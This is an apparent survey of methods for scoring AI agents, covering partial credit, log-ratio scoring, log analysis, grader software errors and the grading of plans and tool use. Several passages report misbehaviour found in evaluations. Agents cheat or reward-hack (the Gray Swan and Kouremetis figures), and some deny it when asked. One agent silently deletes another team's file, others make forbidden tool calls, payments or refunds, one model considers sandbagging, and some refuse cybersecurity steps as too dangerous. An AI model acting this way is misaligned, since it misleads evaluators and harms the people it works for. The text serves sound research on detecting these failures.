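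*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how close an agent came to its goal. For a task such as filling in a spreadsheet, a program compares the current table with the finished one and gives a score from 0 to 1. For other tasks, the researchers list subgoals, and the score is the share the agent has reached. To put a clean egg in the microwave, an agent has to open the fridge, take out the egg, wash it and put it in the microwave, so opening the fridge is worth 0.25. The *progress rate* is the highest score the agent reaches during the run, so it keeps its credit even if it later undoes the work. That would be a poor rule for judging changes to a company's live records.

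Progress rates were most useful when agents failed nearly every task. Two models from 2023, Mistral-7b and Llama2-13b, succeeded on 3.9% and 2.1% of tasks, but their progress rates were 24.6% and 18.9%. The rates had correlations above 0.95 with human ratings of progress, although the raters were four of the paper's own authors. The method needs a single sequence of subgoals for each task, whereas real work can often be done well in several ways. Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems so that each had only one sequence.

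### A small weighted rubric

*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a rubric with only four parts for scoring agents that repair faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. An agent gets 35% of the credit for diagnosis if its answer is closely related to the correct one. The table applies the rubric to two invented agents. The cautious one finds the fault and gives a related diagnosis, but runs out of time before fixing the fault. The hasty one finds, diagnoses and fixes the fault, but breaks something else.

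| Requirement | Weight | Cautious agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the fault | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnoses it correctly | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Fixes it | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Causes no new damage | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted score** | | **0.505** | **0.80** |

A pass-or-fail grader that required all four parts would give both agents 0.

Because the last requirement rewards causing no new damage, an agent that did nothing could score 0.20. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a slide-editing benchmark, avoids this by giving an agent 0 if it makes no relevant progress. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on designing software specifications, instead scores each criterion 1 if the agent's work satisfies it and −1 if the work contradicts it, so a harmful answer scores worse than an empty one.

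### What partial credit adds to a pass rate

Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, had one language model write a checklist for each task and another check each item against the log of the run. A script then added the official verdict as one more item. Three runs at a spreadsheet task all failed the official test but scored 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The agents in the first two had left much of the work undone. In the third, the log supported all nine checklist items, but the official test rejected the saved file, so a developer would start by examining that file.

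Qin and colleagues also compared matched runs with and without a "skill", a set of written instructions that an agent can consult. Both runs failed in 879 pairs, so the pass rate for these pairs was the same with and without the skill. The partial score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of these pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. Some skills may have helped and others hurt, but since gains and losses were almost equally common, they could also come partly from ordinary variation between runs.

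Partial credit can change which model ranks first. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested current models on simulated banking work, running each model eight times on each task. On the 25 single-instruction tasks, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 against 0.438), but Opus completed more runs in full (42.0% against 38.5%). Gemini earned partial credit in 28 of its 200 runs and Opus in only four. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so neither ranking is secure.

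### Re-scoring ALE-Bench and four other benchmarks

Some tasks produce a number that can keep improving after an agent has done enough to pass. *ALE-Bench* (2025) uses past programming contests on problems such as routing and scheduling, where nobody knows the best possible answer. It ranks programs by their contest scores. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) has 498 tasks in which agents speed up real software, and compares each speedup with an expert's.

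Dong and colleagues re-scored published runs from five benchmarks to find out when this extra detail helps to rank agents. They chose a reference for each benchmark, such as the median human contestant, and graded the same runs in three ways. Pass-or-fail grading uses the benchmark's official verdict if there is one, and otherwise whether the run reached the reference. Capped credit also counts partial progress towards the reference, but adds nothing for going beyond it. Uncapped credit keeps rising beyond the reference, up to a limit. The table shows how many tiers (groups of agents that the benchmark cannot tell apart) each method produced among the top ten.

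| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass or fail | Capped credit | Uncapped credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (seven models only) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (data-science competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

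ALE-Bench's official contest score also gives three tiers. When models are graded pass or fail against the median human, five of them pass 39 of the 40 problems and the top ten all tie. Capped credit doesn't help, because nearly half of all runs beat the median human and all get the same full mark. Dong and colleagues recovered the three tiers by keeping pass or fail below the median human and giving extra credit only above it. The third tier is less certain than the second because 40 problems is a small set. In random resamples of the problems, uncapped credit gave at least two tiers 99.6% of the time, while pass or fail always gave one.

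The extra credit did not help on the other three benchmarks. On SWE-fficiency, pass/fail scores already separated the seven models into four tiers, and only credit below the reference added another. The benchmark's official score is continuous but put all seven models in one tier because it uses a harmonic mean, which failed tasks dominate. On MLE-bench, a few extreme results obscured the differences that medals had shown. Few runs on METR's tasks beat the reference, and the published scores do not go above it, so Dong and colleagues could not test credit above that level. Uncapped credit seems useful mainly when many runs already beat the reference.

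When models tie on a benchmark, its makers usually make the test harder. Dong and colleagues simulated this on ALE-Bench by raising the pass mark from the median human's score to the contest winner's. The best models released since the start of 2026 then separated into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every problem. A single pass mark separates only agents whose ability is near it. The simulation did not include the new tasks that a real new version would add.

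Some pass-or-fail tests measure a useful quantity but leave it out of the score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test for query-optimize times the agent's database query, but the score records only whether the time was under a limit. Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 tasks of this kind with four models and reported the measurements. Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the same number of runs. On portfolio-optimization, all of their runs passed, but Opus's median program was 10.9 times as fast as the starting version, compared with 1.3 times for the other two models. With only three runs per task, the measurements gave clearer evidence about individual tasks than about which model was best overall.

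### The clipped log-ratio score

For positive quantities such as runtime or a contest score, Dong and colleagues propose

score = G × min{ 3, max[ 0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base) ] }.

J is the quantity the agent achieved, J_base is a baseline and J_ref is a strong human or expert result. G is 1 if the work passes a validity check and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. For example, the baseline speedup could be 1 (no improvement) and the reference speedup 2.

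| Agent's result | Log-ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup of 0.8 (slower than before) | −0.32 | 0 |
| Speedup of 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Speedup of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Speedup of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Speedup of 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Speedup of 16, but wrong output | 4 | 0 |

The same formula works when lower is better. If the baseline program takes 10 seconds and the reference takes 5, a program that takes 2.5 seconds scores 2.

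The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score should not depend on the unit of time, so it can use only the ratio of J to the baseline. Successive improvements should also add up, so that doubling the speed earns the same credit however fast the program already was. This means f(xy) = f(x) + f(y), and the only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Dividing by log(J_ref / J_base) then gives the reference a score of 1.

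Under linear scoring, the speedup of 16 would score 15, enough to outweigh many ordinary tasks. On ALE-Bench, the top 5% of tasks contributed 79% of the total under linear scoring and 11% under log-ratio scoring. Dong and colleagues still use linear scoring, with the same limits, for quantities with no natural zero, because ratios between such quantities mean little.

Clipping scores at 3 keeps tasks whose reference barely beats the baseline from dominating the average. In one SWE-fficiency task the expert's speedup was only 1.001, so without a clip an agent that doubled the speed would score about 693, and that task alone would have made up a third of the benchmark's total. With the clip, no task can add more than 3/n to an average over n tasks. The limit of 3 is a convention, and clipping affected 4% of runs on ALE-Bench. If many runs reach the limit, Dong and colleagues advise replacing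 the reference with a stronger one.

They also fix the baseline and the reference at a stated date. This keeps old scores comparable and lets two versions of a benchmark share a scale. When each agent was instead scored by its percentile among all the agents tested, adding or removing agents reversed the order of up to a third of pairs. Testers re-run the baseline and reference programs on the same machine as the agent's program, because a newer computer would make every program look faster.

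### When half-finished work is worthless

Partial credit can make unusable work look respectable. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks from the work of junior investment bankers and graded each result on about 150 weighted criteria. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine models tested, met a little over half of the criteria, but bankers judged none of its work ready to send to a client. Even work that scores above 95 out of 100 can fall short of that standard.

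One reply is to make some requirements mandatory. In Bank-World, missing any of these sets the whole score to zero. Rupawalla checked nine tasks for such violations and found 41 runs in which agents made payments without approval or for a different amount than was approved. All 41 scored zero, no matter how much of the other work was right.

Applying this rule everywhere would discard the information that partial credit is meant to provide. *PPT-Eval* softened a similar rule from an earlier benchmark, under which any critical failure sets the score to zero, because it gave nothing to attempts that had made real progress. The stricter rule suits a bank deciding whether to rely on an agent, while the softer one suits a developer trying to improve it. Testers can serve both by publishing the full-completion rate beside the partial score, as Xu and colleagues do. The objection does not apply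 to credit above the reference, since only finished and valid work can earn it.

### Arbitrary weights

Weighting requirements equally is also a choice, as it is with tasks, and it can be a bad one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. Under equal weights, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than a plain answer that correctly names Paris. The ranking in the Kubernetes example also depends on the weights. The cautious agent would outscore the hasty one if causing no new damage counted for more than about 38% of the total instead of 20%, with the other weights shrinking in proportion.

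Larger rubrics seem to be less sensitive to the choice of weights. Lau and colleagues replaced their weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10 with equal weights and with two other scales, then tripled the weight of each category of criteria in turn. GPT-5.4 stayed first every time, and no model moved by more than one place. Tripling a category's weight changed the order of only the third and fourth models, which had originally scored 53.6% and 53.2%. One questionable weight makes little difference among 150 criteria but can change the result of a four-part rubric. As with difficulty levels, readers can apply their own weights if testers publish the separate results.

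### Tasks with no natural quantity

Many tasks have nothing to measure beyond whether the work is right. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a quantity with a threshold. They found no such tests in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench. These samples are small, so the true share of such tests in each of the three benchmarks could be as high as 10% to 15%. Even so, the clipped log-ratio can't apply to most tasks in these benchmarks as they stand.

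Benchmark makers can sometimes redesign a task to measure a quantity, as SWE-fficiency does by asking for faster code instead of a repair. This tests a different skill, so it can't replace a benchmark of repairs. Checklists are another option, but they also have trouble distinguishing repairs that work from those that don't. Qin and colleagues paired a successful run with an unsuccessful one on SWE-bench Verified tasks, and both runs got the same checklist score in 58 of the 74 pairs they could decide. The logs often lacked the evidence to tell the runs apart, and only the official tests showed which repair worked. For such tasks, Dong and colleagues offer stricter tests and a separate record of cost, but no finer measure of quality.

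### Gaming a continuous score

An agent can also raise its score without doing the work. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, an agent could not find the person it was supposed to question, so it gave another user that person's name. A checkpoint based only on the recipient's name could have awarded the points. Qin and colleagues warn that the risk grows if developers train agents on checklist scores, because each item is a small, explicit target that an agent might satisfy with invented evidence.

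To guard against cheating, Starace and colleagues hide the rubric from the agent and re-run its code on a fresh machine to separate results the code produces from results the agent typed in. Continuous measurements can also expose cheating. In the Terminal-Bench re-run, two runs by GPT-5.3-Codex passed by exploiting the test, and both stood out in the printed measurements.

The main defence is the validity check, G in the formula, which gives a wrong program a score of 0 however fast it runs. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser check, counting partial credit only if the run ended normally and left a result that the grader could read. This excludes crashed runs but would not catch wrong answers or cheating.

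Validity checks have to be stricter when a solution can score higher than the reference. If a weak test, like some in SWE-bench Verified, accepts a program that skips half its work, a pass-or-fail benchmark gives the program 1, the same as a correct solution, while the clipped log-ratio could give it 3.

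## Recording trajectories and checking scores against them

A validity check catches only the kinds of bad work that its writer anticipated. To find out whether an agent earned its score, evaluators have to look at what it did during the run, which requires a good enough record. *Log analysis* is the systematic reading of such records, by people or language models, to find out how results came about.

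### What a record needs to contain

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the record of a run into inputs (everything the agent had before it acted), execution, and outputs (the submission and its grading). The table splits these further and gives, for each piece, a question that evaluators cannot answer without it.

| Part of the record | Contents | Question it answers |
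|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task instructions, prompts, available tools, limits on time and steps | Did the agent break a rule, or did nobody tell it the rule? |
| Model outputs | Messages, reasoning where available, every tool call | Did the agent do what it told the user it had done? |
| Environment responses | Tool results, error messages, changes to files and databases | Did the agent lack the ability, or did a tool fail? |
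| Submission | The final answer or files | Would a different grader have reached the same verdict? |
| Grader's decision | The grader's version, its tests or rubric, its verdict | Did the grader run, and did it apply the right criteria? |
| Status of the run | Why and when the run ended, what it used | Did the agent fail, or did the run crash? |

The inputs can be hard to reconstruct afterwards because some come from the benchmark, some from the scaffold and some from the model provider.

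Leaving tool calls out of the record can hide the behaviour a test is meant to detect. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, re-examined the published results of GAP, a benchmark that tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. Judged by their text alone, 4,855 responses were safe. In 1,002 of these (20.6%), the agent made a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those 1,002 it also refused the request in its text.

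Environment responses can show faults in the test itself. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case from AgentHarm, another safety benchmark. Its error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in a test. Researchers discovered this only later, and could not have done so from the models' messages and scores alone.

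When the submission and the grading criteria are available, outsiders can score the same work under a different rule. Masters and colleagues did this for τ-bench and found that the choice of grader changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On MLE-bench's data-science competitions, the same submissions had a pass rate of 34.2% when they had to beat the median competitor and 13.3% when they had to win a gold medal. Readers who see only two published scores can't tell whether the difference comes from the agents or the grading rules.

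The status of each run matters because testers differ in how they score crashed and empty runs. SWE-agent and Agentless, two agents based on the same version of GPT-4o, attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent submitted nothing on 50 tasks and Agentless on four. Their scores differ by 15.6 points if a missing submission counts as a failure and by 13.3 points if it is excluded. Masters and colleagues also inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the score.

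### How a pass or a fail can mislead

People infer from benchmark scores that an agent has some ability, that the ability will be useful in real work, and that the agent is safe to deploy. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a pass or a fail cannot support these inferences without evidence of how the agent reached it. They read hundreds of logs and compared the problems they found with reports from organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

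A score can overstate ability when an agent gets the right answer without doing the intended work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton, runs many agents on nine benchmarks with shared software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes eight cases in which agents taking AssistantBench, a test of web research, found the benchmark's published answers online.

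A score can also understate ability. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of research papers, and its grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers. As a result, evaluators underestimated the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%.

An accurate score may still be a poor guide to usefulness. METR found that project maintainers would reject nearly half of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. Many of these worked but were hard to read or ignored the project's standards.

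A pass can hide harmful actions. In a study of web agents that had to follow a written safety policy, nearly 40% of the successful runs broke it. More recently, in August 2026, a British safety evaluation found agents taking unauthorised actions online (Stokel-Walker, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

Kirgis and colleagues chose these examples because something had gone wrong, so they show that each problem occurs but not how common it is. To find that out, evaluators have to analyse a whole set of logs.

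### Four principles for log analysis

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with the inference they want to test, because it determines how much proof the analysis needs. An evaluator who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database needs only a few confirmed cases. Such cases are rare and easy to check by hand, so the main danger is missing one. An evaluator who wants to estimate how much some behaviour affects success must also avoid false alarms, because missed cases and false alarms would both bias the estimate.

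The next principle is to confirm that the logs contain everything needed to answer the question. For example, an analyst needs an agent's full instructions to judge whether it cheated, and the result of each run to relate a behaviour to success. According to Kirgis and colleagues, missing information of this kind is what most often blocks an analysis.

To label logs reliably, evaluators then write a *rubric*, a step-by-step procedure for deciding whether a log contains the behaviour, and refine it by reading examples. Before trusting the labels, they compare them with human judgements on logs they did not use to write the rubric. This check matters most when a language model does the labelling, since LLM judges make mistakes.

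A simple search of the logs is often not enough. Dubois and colleagues ran agents ten times on each of 40 cybersecurity tasks and got unexpectedly low scores. When they read some of the logs, they found that agents had declined to take important steps, sometimes calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. The low scores therefore partly reflected unwillingness rather than inability. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrased them in many ways.

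Reading every log is usually impractical, so Dubois and colleagues suggest where to look first. Passes in suspiciously few steps may be shortcuts, and runs that ended near a limit may point to faulty tools or a badly designed task. They also recommend checking tasks with mixed results across repeated runs, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

The last of the four principles is to measure how the labels relate to the results. The evaluator first counts how often the behaviour occurs in passing and failing runs. If nearly all the cheating occurred in failing runs, it hardly inflated the score. The evaluator can then calculate a *risk ratio*, the success rate of runs with the behaviour divided by the success rate of runs without it.

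Suppose an agent passes 20% of the runs in which a tool fails and 50% of the others. The risk ratio is 0.4, but repairing the tool might not raise the 20% to 50%, because hard tasks may require more tool calls, which gives the tool more chances to fail. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting for differences between tasks and models, and running an experiment before claiming a cause. The research organisation Transluce ran such an experiment on a cybersecurity benchmark by installing software packages missing from the scaffold, and performance rose by 10%.

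### Errors in half of the τ-bench Airline tasks

Kirgis and colleagues applied these principles to τ-bench Airline, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's written policy and changes bookings in a database. They used results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all run in the same simple scaffold, and measured success by pass^5.

The researchers first looked for suspicious tasks, those that agents solved in fewer than 5% of runs or on which more capable models did relatively worse. These tasks helped them write a rubric for deciding whether a flaw in the benchmark had caused a failure. Two LLM judges then applied the rubric to the logs. Each judge saw the instructions, policy, log and expected answer, and the researchers checked every task by hand afterwards.

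They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks:

- In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids.
- In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous. One referred to a "wasted" certificate without explaining what that meant.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the grader was faulty. One answer key had a date of birth that did not match the one in the database.

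Removing these faulty tasks, which made up half the total, raised the average pass^5 across the 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that, on average, the models solved a faulty task five times in a row only about 1.6% of the time.

After finishing their audit, Kirgis and colleagues discovered a separate one at Amazon that had flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which they had also flagged. The audits mostly agreed, but people can reasonably disagree about whether an instruction is ambiguous. The two LLM judges flagged 35 and 33 tasks, so the manual check removed many false alarms.

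The rubric covered only failed runs, so the audit could find errors that lowered scores but not errors that raised them. τ-bench has at least one known error that raises scores, because its grader counts some empty responses as successes. The corrected 40.0% is probably closer to the models' real ability than 20.8%, but it could still be too high for some of them.

The researchers then asked how well pass^5 predicts an agent's behaviour with real customers, who may press it to bend the rules. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is told to push for something the policy forbids. An LLM judge looked for runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often.

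An improper refund would normally fail the task because it leaves the database in the wrong state. The log analysis also shows what kind of failure occurred, which matters to an airline because a refund it did not owe costs more than an unanswered question. The fourfold ratio is a rough estimate because it comes from only 13 tasks, and both models are now old. Still, the comparison shows that two agents with similar pass^5 can pose quite different risks.

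### Runs that the grader never scored

Scores can be wrong even when the tasks are sound, because the software that runs the grader and stores its verdicts can have errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) recalculates published results from the logs of the HAL and τ²-bench leaderboards (τ²-bench is the successor to τ-bench).

HAL tested nine models on τ-bench Airline with two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and HAL's own Generalist, which also works on other benchmarks. On the 41 tasks whose solution involves reading or changing the database, Generalist passed 30% of its runs, 13 percentage points fewer than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents are much less accurate.

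The gap arose because the grader scored 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of Generalist's. τ-bench computes a score only when the agent calls a tool that closes the conversation or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist often sent a final message and quit. In most of these runs, the simulated customer did not reply with the stop signal, so the grader never ran and HAL stored the run as a failure.

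Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment and applied τ-bench's own scoring rule. Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the 13-point gap became a tie. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up, where the rule passes any run that leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require changing the database, the pass rate rose from 28% to 33%. In all 23 runs behind this increase, the agent had made the required change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

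The tie is an average across nine models. Generalist still trails for seven of them, though mostly by less than before, and there are too few runs to settle the smallest differences. Kapoor and colleagues also found task-specific scaffolds ahead in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, and Liu's correction does not affect those results. A general-purpose scaffold may well reduce accuracy somewhat, but the τ-bench Airline results no longer suggest that the reduction is large.

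Liu found another error in the logs themselves. To check a run, τ-bench's grader carries out the correct solution in the agent's environment, which adds the grader's steps to the list of the agent's actions. These steps appeared in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools but the list showed a complete correct solution, so anyone who graded these trajectories would have given the agent credit for the grader's work.

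HAL's cost figures were also unreliable, because the software counted some model calls twice. It reported exactly double the true cost for 70 of 134 runs of whole benchmarks, including one listed at $149.98 instead of $74.99. On τ²-bench, re-scoring old logs with newer software lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points. The newer software failed to recognise one type of agent and rebuilt the environment without some of its tools, but still printed a score for each.

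All of these errors produced believable numbers, so nobody could have spotted them from the scores alone. Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader scored, labelling each recorded action with whoever took it, and naming the grader version behind each score. Readers would have been wary immediately of a 30% pass rate published with a note that the grader had scored only 51% of runs.

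HAL's maintainers confirmed its three errors within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but they had not corrected the archived numbers by early November 2026. Liu examined only two leaderboards, so the audit cannot show how common such errors are elsewhere. Liu's first analysis misclassified 73 of Generalist's runs because it looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record, and in those runs they were in the middle.

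### How often agents cheat

Agents sometimes score well by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the intended task, which NIST and others call *reward hacking*. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test for this behaviour, in December 2026. The test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated, and averages the shares. It covers 20 models, eight of which are in the table. The figures for Grok and the two Claude models come from a Ukrainian news report by InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

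| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly as interfering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

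Readers can't use these rates to correct scores on other benchmarks. They count cheating in all runs, not just in those that passed, and they apply to Gray Swan's own scenarios. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured the effect on a pass rate directly by auditing 1,518 trajectories from 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction against cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The rate of honest solutions was therefore

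41.5% × (1 − 0.371) = 26.1%.

The strictest warning in the instructions reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Kouremetis contrasts these results with an earlier NIST audit of another set of cybersecurity logs, which found cheating in only 0.3% of them. The rate evidently depends heavily on the models and tasks, and probably also on how closely the auditors look.

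Reading the log is more reliable than asking the agent whether it cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

### Whether better benchmarks would be enough

Many of these problems come from faulty tests, so fixing the tests might seem better than reading the logs. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks should be secure by design, and they turn eight recurring flaws into a checklist for benchmark developers.

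Kirgis and colleagues accept that a properly built benchmark would in theory remove the need for log analysis, at least for checking that scores reflect ability. They doubt that anyone can build one for long and open-ended tasks, because agents will find shortcuts that even careful evaluators do not foresee. Several of them work for organisations that make log-analysis software, so they have some interest in this conclusion, but the evidence supports them. Wang and colleagues drew their eight flaws from incidents that people had already noticed. Liu's errors were mostly outside the tasks, and HAL would have stored Generalist's unscored runs as failures even if all 50 tasks had been perfect.

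However, some of these errors were easier to find than others. HAL could have caught the unscored runs by counting them, but someone had to read closely to notice that an expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. A benchmark team that fixes known flaws and publishes simple counts may need to read only a sample of its logs, but it still has to record all of them because it cannot know in advance which ones it will need.

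### Whether only outcomes matter

A different objection is that an agent succeeds even if it does so in an unexpected way. On this view, evaluators should not dictate how an agent works, and they can test separately for dangerous behaviour or recurring weaknesses.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses a test with real use. A benchmark is meant to predict what an agent will do later, and an agent that succeeded because of a quirk of the test may fail when the scaffold or environment changes. Some warning signs also don't change the outcome. In one evaluation, OpenAI's model o3 considered deliberately underperforming before it answered honestly. Its answer matched that of a model that had never considered underperforming, but an evaluator concerned with safety would want to know the difference.

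The objection is strongest when the grader checks everything the user cares about. If thorough tests confirm that a program is correct and fast, its owner has little reason to mind how the agent wrote it. The agent that deleted another team's file also met its stated goal, but a grader could have caught the deletion by checking more of the final state. So that case supports checking outcomes more thoroughly as much as it supports reading logs. However, checking the final answer would not reveal that an agent copied it from a published solution, because the answer is the same either way.

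## Scoring planning, tool use and recovery from mistakes

Evaluators can use a trajectory to check a score, and can also grade the trajectory itself for how well the agent planned, used its tools and dealt with its mistakes. Grading methods differ so much that the same short run can pass under some and fail under others.

### Four ways to grade a refund

In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's agent to refund order 1428. The agent takes six steps:

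1. It verifies the customer's identity.
2. It looks up order 1482 by mistake.
3. It sees that the item is wrong and looks up order 1428.
4. It checks the refund policy.
5. It refunds $40.
6. It sends a confirmation.

The customer gets the right refund, so an outcome grader passes the run. The test's reference path has the same steps as the run, except for the mistaken lookup.

| Method | What it checks | Grade for this run |
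|---|---|---|
| Path matching, exact | The run has the reference steps in order and no others | Fail |
| Path matching, in order | The reference steps appear in order, with extra steps allowed | Pass |
| Path matching, any order | The reference steps all appear | Pass |
| Step rules | Certain conditions hold at every step | Pass, if order 1482 is the same customer's |
| Rubric | An LLM judge scores the run against written criteria | Probably high |
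| Error localization | Where each error began and whether the agent fixed it | One error, from step 2, fixed at step 3 |

Path matching needs only a short program, but the result depends on how strict the match is. An any-order match would also pass an agent that paid the refund before checking the policy. Partial scores can mislead too. A survey of evaluation methods by Lassiter and Bent (2026), *Defining AI Agents*, includes a formula that compares the two paths position by position:

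adherence = positions where the steps are the same / length of the shorter path.

The refund run scores only 1/5 because the extra lookup puts every later step out of position. Precision and recall, which the survey also covers, are less affected by the extra lookup. Recall is 100% because the agent made all five necessary calls, and precision is 83% because five of its six calls were necessary.

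Step rules let the agent choose its own route but penalise any breach along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) includes four such rules for customer service: the agent must follow the company's policy, describe that policy accurately, have done what it claims to have done, and report facts that match what its tools returned. One breach at any step fails the rule. If order 1482 belonged to someone else, the refund agent would have opened a stranger's record, and finding the right order afterwards would not undo the breach.

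Rubrics can cover qualities that are hard to check with code, such as whether an explanation was clear, but the grade depends on the rubric's wording and on the judge. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores adherence to a plan from 0 to 3 and ignores extra steps and retries unless they displace a planned step. The refund run would probably get a 3, though a rubric for efficient tool use might deduct a point for its extra lookup.

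Error localization gives a developer a place to start looking. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) combines it with grades for the whole run. In one example, an agent had to find two figures in a YouTube video and made up an answer. Human annotators identified four problems. Judging each step separately caught a badly formatted tool call and the invented answer, but missed a poor search and a failure to adapt after repeated errors. Judging the run as a whole caught all four problems except the badly formatted call.

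By default, Madvil and colleagues' system fails any run that contains a failed step. The refund run would fail if the judge marked the wrong lookup as an error, even though the agent corrected it at once. Testers can choose a more lenient rule. Two earlier collections of runs with marked errors contain only failures, so they have no cases like the refund run. Madvil and colleagues used a third, TRAIL, which marks 841 errors in 148 runs, some successful and some failed.

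### Good plans and faithful execution

Planning needs at least two measures, because an agent can follow a bad plan or abandon a good one. *Plan coverage* is the share of a task's requirements that the plan addresses. If the refund agent had planned everything except the policy check, its plan would cover four of the five requirements, or 80%. *Plan adherence* is how closely the agent follows the plan.

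Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured adherence in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software. Its standard instructions set out four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers calculated three quantities:

- *completeness*, the share of the planned phases that appear in the run
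- *order*, the largest number of phases whose first appearances are in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases
- *fidelity*, the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together

The overall score is the cube root of their product.

| Run | Completeness | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
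| Reproduce, navigate, patch, validate | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Navigate, patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| All four in order, then the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure. Running a project's existing tests is good practice, but it lowers the score because the plan includes only new tests.

Agents followed the plan more closely in runs that fixed the bug, but this may be because easy bugs let an agent work through the phases without trouble. Liu and colleagues got better evidence by altering the plan. Removing the plan lowered the success rate, and a poor plan lowered it further. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and raised success. However, adding sensible early phases sometimes did harm, apparently because they clashed with how the model had learned to work. The four models were older or smaller, such as DeepSeek-R1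 and GPT-5 mini, so stronger agents may depend less on a written plan.

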